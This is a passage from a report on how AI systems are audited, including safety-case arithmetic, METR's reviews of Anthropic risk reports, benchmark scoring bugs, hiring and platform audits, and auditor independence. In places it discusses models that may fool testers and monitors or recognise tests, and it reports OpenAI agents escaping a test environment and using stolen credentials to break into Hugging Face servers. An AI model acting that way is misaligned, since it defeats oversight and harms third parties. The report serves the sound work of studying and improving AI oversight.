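| The assistant gets people to mention the decisive symptoms | User trial | 10% |
| People told to go to hospital go promptly | Follow-up of trial participants | 5% |
| Customers get the version that the auditor tested | Hashes and monitoring | 1% |
| Staff notice and correct serious errors | Incident records | 5% |

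The doubts about the five steps add up to 23%, so the auditor can be at least 77% confident that every step holds, however the steps are related. If the steps fail independently, the figure is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 79%. Confidence can't exceed 90% in any case, because there is a 10% doubt about the weakest step. If the steps are independent, halving that doubt with a better user trial would raise the 79% figure to 83%, whereas removing all doubt about the version would raise it only to 80%.

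These figures measure confidence in the argument. The claim may still be true if a step fails, perhaps because most people with chest pain call an ambulance whatever an assistant tells them. The calculation also leaves out any route to harm that the author didn't think of.

When a safety case contains several barriers and harm requires all of them to fail, the probabilities of failure are multiplied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. With illustrative figures (not Anthropic's) of a 2% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail, the risk would be 0.8%. But a model able to fool its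 testers may also be able to fool the software that monitors it. If the safeguards would fail 90% of the time against such a model, the risk would be 1.8%.

The same problem arises when several pieces of evidence support one claim. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four sub-claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". They rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Suppose the chance of misalignment starts at 20% and each piece of evidence halves the odds. Four independent pieces reduce the chance to 1.5%, but if they overlap so much that they count as only two, it falls to 5.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken at least two of the four at once.

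### The EU's code and the reporting templates

The European Union has the most detailed official standard for this kind of evidence. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity here means that the result is correct for the test as the evaluator ran it, without flaws in the method. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

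Under the Code, developers should also elicit a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and give evaluators enough time, computing power and access. They should normally bring in independent external evaluators too, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. When they report to the EU's AI Office, they must explain why they consider the risk acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning, which serve as the expiry clause of an audit opinion.

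The Code sets no general numerical standard for "rigour", such as a minimum sample size or detection rate, so two developers could both claim to comply even if their evidence differed greatly in strength.

Reporting templates are more specific. STREAM (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, and its first version covers chemistry and biology. Eval Factsheets (2025) is a questionnaire about how an evaluation works. *Audit Cards* (2025) documents the circumstances of an audit. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about benchmarks, test runs and models in one record, which software fills in largely from published sources.

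| Template | What the evaluator has to disclose | What a reader still won't learn |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Which threat the test represents, how the model was prompted, how people score on the same test, and how the result affected the conclusion | How the company behaves outside the test |
| Eval Factsheets | Who made the evaluation and why, what it contains, how scoring works, and evidence that it is valid and reliable | Whether a given result justifies a release |
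| Evaluation Cards | The exact part of a benchmark behind each score, the settings, who ran the test, and whether other reports agree | Decisions that left no published trace |
| Audit Cards | Who the auditors are, what access they had, and what protected the process from interference | Details of each measurement |

An auditor writing an opinion could attach a STREAM report or a factsheet for each test and use the headings of an audit card for the engagement as a whole.

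Published results fall far short of any of these. Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider both reported the same result, the outsider supplied the settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

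Their software can only find what somebody has published, so a developer may have recorded settings that don't appear in these figures. An auditor with access to the developer can ask for those settings.

### METR's opinions on Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. These reviews are among the few public opinions on a complete safety argument. In them, METR judges separately whether the conclusion is right and whether Anthropic's evidence shows it, two judgements that a simple pass verdict would merge.

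The clearest example is METR's review in May of Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

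METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR published its original review, which let readers see what Anthropic had first submitted. It also published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, but told readers to rely on the original.

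METR isn't always so critical of the evidence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same model, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

The August report got a harsher review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

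That last doubt weakens the report as evidence the most. Suppose Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who had put the chance of high risk at 20% should still put it at about 16% after reading the verdict.

An opinion that relies on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly, since the next model will have fewer limits. Even for current models, the limits are hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not use them to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. That may be right,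 but it is an estimate of how far a trend has progressed, and it needs renewing with every release. METR (2026) has concluded that assessing a company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model when it is released to the public.

### What withheld evidence does to an opinion

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

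A second team, METR, had far more access but could publish far less of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much is missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team might have read it differently.

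METR's companion to that assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and a 5% error either way would give a range from 1.87 to 2.07. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty that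 readers would need to judge how close the company was to the threshold.

In both cases, the private material was less reassuring than the public version. Two cases from one company don't establish a rule, but they are a good reason for an auditor to say whether the private material is more or less reassuring, even if the contract forbids revealing what it is.

### Fixed criteria, expert judgement and the charge of prematurity

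With fixed criteria, different auditors should reach the same verdict on the same evidence, and a company knows in advance what it has to achieve. A threshold can also trigger action before everyone agrees about the danger. METR could say that models had plausibly crossed a warning line and still judge the catastrophic risk to be low, because a warning is supposed to come early.

But a precise criterion can still measure the wrong thing, as spending did in the American hospitals, and companies learn to aim for whatever the criterion measures. The company may also rewrite the criterion. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Such updates may well be improvements, but an auditor should report the result under both the old and new thresholds so that readers can tell whether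 the model or the rule has changed.

Experts can notice problems that rule-writers did not foresee, such as the miscounted survey response. But outsiders have trouble telling a sound judgement from a careless or friendly one. Auditors can reduce this problem by writing down their estimates separately before discussing them, publishing the spread, and attaching probabilities to events that people can later observe. If an auditor gives a 10% chance to each of 50 such events, about five should happen.

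*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring the risk. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes that outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy one another's safety measures, scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and readers could tell competent evaluators from lenient ones.

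This objection is strong for the claims Cotra has in mind. Anthropic's four sub-claims about misalignment can't be checked the way an error rate can, and an auditor who marked them "verified" would make them seem more precise than they are. But the objection doesn't apply to auditing in general, because people can agree on what counts as a false statement about vaccines or an unequal shortlisting rate, and an auditor can measure both.

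An auditor can also do useful work on the harder claims without an agreed pass mark. In its May review, METR found specific errors in an argument without first settling how much risk is acceptable. Where criteria are missing, the auditor can give an opinion on whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion and issue a disclaimer on whether the system is safe enough.

Cotra accepts that even when the evidence is published, companies will redact some of it to protect their intellectual property. In the October assessment, they redacted the most important part. Until that changes, readers will have to rely partly on the auditor's judgement, and the auditor should state in the opinion where they must do so.

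### A common grading table

The same nine questions apply to evidence from every level. For each question, an auditor can give 2 points if the evidence meets the description in the table and a reader can check this, 1 if it meets the description only partly or only the company says it does, and 0 if it doesn't meet the description or nobody has reported whether it does.

It is safer to let the lowest grade limit the opinion than to add up the points, because a large and precise study of the wrong outcome would still get a respectable total. Reasonable assurance would require a 2 on every question the claim depends on. A 1 on any of them would allow limited assurance at most, and a 0 would mean a disclaimer on that claim.

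Each grade rates a piece of evidence as support for a specific claim. The Barcelona agency's records compare men with women, which is the right comparison for a claim that women reached the shortlist for full-time jobs less often. The same records get a 0 on comparison for a claim that women lost out to equally qualified men, because they don't include qualifications.

| Question | Model | Interaction | System |
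|---|---|---|---|
| Does it measure what the claim is about? | Experts find that the items cover the concept, and scores agree with other measures of it | The main outcome is something people do | The outcome is the one that matters to the people affected, or a validated proxy |
| Did the auditor fix the criterion first? | Registered with the prompts and settings | Registered with the main outcome and the number of participants | Registered before anyone analysed the records |
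| Is this the system in use? | Hashes or monitoring tie the tested version to the service | Participants used the product that customers use | Records show which version and procedures applied on each date |
| Do the cases match the claim? | Random sample from a defined population of inputs | Participants resemble the users in skill, age and language | Sites, groups and dates are those in the claim |
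| Is the comparison fair? | Qualified people or an earlier version, on the same items | People assigned at random to their usual alternatives | Similar sites or people without the system |
| Is it precise enough? | The interval allows for grouped items, prompt wording and judges' errors | The whole interval lies on one side of the threshold | The interval allows for repeat entries and for people at one site resembling each other |
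| Would it have revealed a fault? | Known detection rate for this kind of fault, and no sign that the model recognises the test | Enough participants to detect the smallest harm that matters | Two independent sources show how many incidents the records miss |
| Who controlled the evidence? | The auditor chose the items and ran the test | The auditor assigned the participants, and graders didn't know the groups | The auditor drew the records and marked every refusal and redaction |
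| Does the opinion say when it lapses? | On new weights, instructions or tools | On a new interface or a different kind of user | On new procedures, staff or population |

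## Checking the auditors and whether audits change anything

An audit opinion can be wrong. A clinic that relies on one about the vaccine chatbot trusts that the auditor drew the sample properly, that the scoring software worked and that the company's fee did not influence the verdict. Others can check the sample and the software by testing the audit. The fee's influence is harder to check and depends on who hires auditors and on what terms.

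### Testing an audit

The check that takes the least work is reanalysis, in which a second analyst recalculates the results from the auditor's raw data. This catches arithmetic errors and miscoded answers, like the missing survey response that Anthropic had counted as negative. It doesn't catch bad data, because both analysts use the same data. Reanalysis is possible only if the auditor keeps every question, reply, grade and line of scoring code.

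A second team can also repeat the audit from scratch with the same criterion. Suppose one team finds 30 false answers in 1,000 and another finds 55 in a new sample of 1,000. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about ±1.8 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The teams should then check whether they tested the same version of the system and used the same prompts and grading rules. Agreement between teams is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because two teams with the same faulty answer key will make the same mistakes.

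In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in a pilot. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a supplied text. Later rounds by the wider network of institutes covered AI agents, mainly to compare testing methods rather than to rank models.

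Systems with planted faults can be used to measure how often a particular auditor misses a fault, which reanalysis and repetition can't show. The same method works for testing a search method. Medical laboratories already accept this kind of check. An outside organiser sends them samples with known contents and compares their results. An auditor of AI systems who found 18 of 20 planted faults would have a detection rate between 70% and 97%. The set should also include sound systems, to measure false alarms. Ideally the auditor wouldn't know which jobs were tests, but that is hard to arrange when a real audit involves weeks of contact with a company's staff.

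### Five mistakes that the results don't reveal

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for and recorded mistakes in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They used a common method in which the auditor first rewords a question without changing its meaning, which should not affect the score, and then changes the meaning, which on many benchmarks should change it. They ran the audit on two small open models, with 200 questions per benchmark.

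In one mistake, the software changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring code built its own prompt, so the new labels never reached the model. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of these edits had any effect, and a reader would have wrongly concluded that the model was perfectly stable when the labels changed.

Another mistake came from the software that picked answers out of the models' written replies. For one model on TruthfulQA, it could find an answer in only 44% of the replies and marked the rest wrong. When an edit changed how the model phrased its replies, the score changed because the software could find answers in more or fewer of them.

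The scoring also departed from some benchmarks' own rules. On CrowS-Pairs, the software treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer. One model's score of 0.99 therefore meant that it had preferred the stereotype almost every time, although the score could be mistaken for near-perfect fairness. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, the code searched for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, so the code gave the same default answer each time and measured no effect from rewording. The researchers had introduced this bug while fixing an earlier one.

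An earlier version of the software calculated confidence intervals incorrectly. The analysis should compare each question with its own reworded version, but the software resampled the two sets separately, which breaks the pairing and tends to make the intervals too wide. The evidence for this error is weaker because it comes from an old result for a model outside the main study.

The remaining mistake is misinterpreting an unchanged score. If a model's score stays the same when a question swaps one social group for another, either the benchmark is broken or the model is fair. One model scored 34% on BBQ, about what guessing would achieve with three options, and swapping the groups did not change its score. Fixing the scoring cannot show which explanation is right.

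The researchers propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals. Three combinations were unsuitable for the method, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two passed every check then in force.

This self-audit shows that these mistakes can produce plausible results and that a repair can introduce a new fault, but a single self-audit can't show how common the mistakes are in other people's work. Li, Fan and Zhuang want auditors to publish a log of each bug, including the wrong figure it produced and how much the repair changed it. An outside analyst with the raw prompts and replies could have caught most of these bugs.

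### New York's hiring audits

New York City has the best-known mandatory audits of AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and ethnicity using the disparate impact ratio, but the law sets no minimum for that ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18, or about 5%, had posted audit reports. Of the published audits, 96% reported ratios above the 0.80 rule of thumb.

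The figures don't show that most employers break the law or that most tools are fair. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. The 18 reports would mean that half of the employers covered by the law complied if 36 of the 391 used such a tool, but only 5% if 360 did. Nobody outside the companies knows how many did, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.

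The same discretion can inflate the pass rate. Imagine that 100 employers commission audits and 30 of the tools have ratios below 0.80. If 27 of those 30 employers then decide that the law doesn't apply to them and publish nothing, the public sees 73 audits, and 70 of them (96%) report passing ratios. The true pass rate is 70%. A law could prevent this by requiring employers to register each tool before its audit and file every result, and by having the regulator decide which tools are covered.

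In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had also relied on complaints, though job seekers rarely know that a tool has screened them out, and it had received only two.

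### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors rate the company's compliance with each of its duties, such as assessing the risk that its service spreads illegal content, as positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company then has a month to say how it will act on the auditors' recommendations.

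The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits, and most of the individual verdicts were favourable. Some auditors gave no verdict on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were the most disputed.

The rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use. But the Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risk without saying how to measure any of these qualities, so auditors often relied on the platform's own definitions and benchmarks. Such a positive verdict shows that a company did what it said it would. It is much weaker evidence that the measures reduced any harm. To show that, an auditor would need the kind of comparison described in the section on deployed systems.

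### What happens after an audit

Audits can lead companies to fix faults. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their audit of face-classification software, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

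The comparison suggests that being named mattered, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products the first time, and they may have been improving as well.

Such results are not typical. In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2024) reviewed audits by academics, regulators, journalists, campaigners, law firms and consultants, and found that only some led to accountability. They attribute the difference to each audit's design, methods and surrounding institutions. That fits the face-classification case, where the auditors named specific products, published a figure that each company could improve, and measured again later.

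The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looks for the same link in frontier AI. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. For 154 (86.0%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

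Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as having no response. To count as responding, a company had to describe a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly link it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded. The figure does show how rarely an outsider can confirm that anything changed.

Evaluators could reduce that uncertainty about an audit's effect without waiting for companies to credit the audit. They could rerun the test on the next version, as Raji and Buolamwini did, and add new questions in case the company had trained on the old ones. They could also test for some comparable faults that nobody had reported, which would help separate the audit's effect from general improvement.

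### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, is the best evidence that an auditor's terms of work affect the findings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly selected some plants for a different arrangement. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

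The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than measuring an AI system. Rechecking readings works only if a second measurement can expose a false one, which is another reason to make AI audits repeatable.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Developers had carried out 68% of the evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and in some cases they received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose.

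METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't depend on fees. It still depends on companies for access to their models, and they give it tokens that it uses in its evaluations, research and engineering. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

Donors can create a different kind of conflict of interest. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht expects opponents of regulation to draw attention to links between evaluators and the people who campaign for mandatory evaluations. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary for-profit companies with less of a mission, and that bodies with no stake in the industry decide where to employ them. The second half of this proposal matters more, because a for-profit auditor that needs its client's next contract has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy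 company Enron and $27 million for other services to it, a year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

The Digital Services Act limits some of these conflicts. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, must not take a fee that depends on the result, and must not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses the auditor. A regulator could instead charge companies a levy and assign auditors itself, as in Gujarat.

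Companies may also control which evidence the public sees. For its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. This arrangement protects the auditor's conclusions better than a right to veto publication would, but a company can still withhold evidence that would have persuaded a sceptic.

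### An overseer for auditors

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee financial auditors. The board registers firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year. A similar body for AI could reanalyse raw data from past audits, commission occasional repeats, and send auditors systems with planted faults.

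Three American states have started with more modest steps, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills. California's AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A companion law, SB 813, calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors.

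A register of auditors can keep out firms with no relevant skills, but qualifications don't show how many faults an auditor finds. Before licensing auditors for high-stakes work, an overseer could require their detection and false alarm rates to be measured on test systems. The overseer would have to keep making new test systems, because auditors would learn the old ones.

Licensing has drawbacks as well. Brundage and colleagues put even the lowest of their assurance levels at several hundred thousand dollars per audit, and compliance work would add to that. Large accounting firms can absorb such costs more easily than a university laboratory or a small specialist firm can. A broad state ban on unregistered audits could also stop academics and journalists from testing products without a company's permission. A sensible law would exempt them and regulate only auditors whose opinions companies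 use to show compliance.

The overseer can also be captured, because few people understand frontier models well enough to judge an audit of one, and many of those who do have worked for the developers or hope to. Publishing the overseer's inspection results would let outsiders see whether it ever finds problems. The Belfer Center study, which compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, also recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. These procedures would cover what happens to the faults auditors find, which accreditation does not.

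### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor with good access still depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

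OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

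The researchers dispute this. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies as it went along. They say Korbak made every effort to follow those policies as they stood at the time.

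The other two cases concern different conduct. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for that access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

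Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. The two accounts of Korbak's case may overlap, since an employee whose job is to give information to an auditor can break a confidentiality rule while doing that job, particularly if the rule is new or unclear. A company also has a legitimate interest in enforcing such rules, because an audit doesn't entitle outsiders to everything an employee knows.

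Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI may use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to keep that promise and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

Clear rules would help whichever account is right. An audit contract can name the employees who deal with the auditor, list what they may share without asking permission, and say who decides doubtful cases. It can also forbid retaliation against employees for sharing anything within those limits. If a company dismisses a main contact during or soon after an audit, the auditor should disclose this, because other staff may have held back as a result.

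### The rules in December 2026

Most of the new rules require hiring or registering auditors, but no one has yet defined what evidence the auditors need. The state entries in the table follow the Transparency Coalition's account, and the accord's dates come from Stan.

| Measure | What is settled | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies form safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as a pass, and when the audit has to end |
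| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers need an independent audit every year, under rules on access, retention and publication | How much evidence is enough, which none of those three kinds of rule settles |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must register, and working groups will propose standards | The standards themselves |
| Virginia HB 797 | A commission studies licensing, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027 | Whether the state will license auditors, and on what evidence of skill |
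| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2026 | Any minimum sample size or detection rate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Duties for uses such as hiring apply from December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2028 | Technical standards for showing compliance |

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without criteria, or help to write the criteria and then audit against them. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January, according to White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post, but the standards are due the same day, which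 leaves the committee little to review.

The accord also has independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An auditor using that criterion would have passed the American hospital software, because it predicted spending as intended.

The US government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The government has kept the framework confidential, so outsiders can't assess its standard of evidence. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates used the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to release it.

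The state standards will be hard to write, partly because, as CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out, there is little agreement on the main risks or how they might arise. Even without that agreement, legislators could improve the evidence by requiring auditors to register their criteria in advance, keep raw data for reanalysis, and report their detection rates or say that they don't know them.

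EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk uses partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Once those duties apply, most providers of hiring, credit and education systems will be able to assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. The quality of the evidence for these systems will depend mainly on the standards and on how often national authorities ask to see it.
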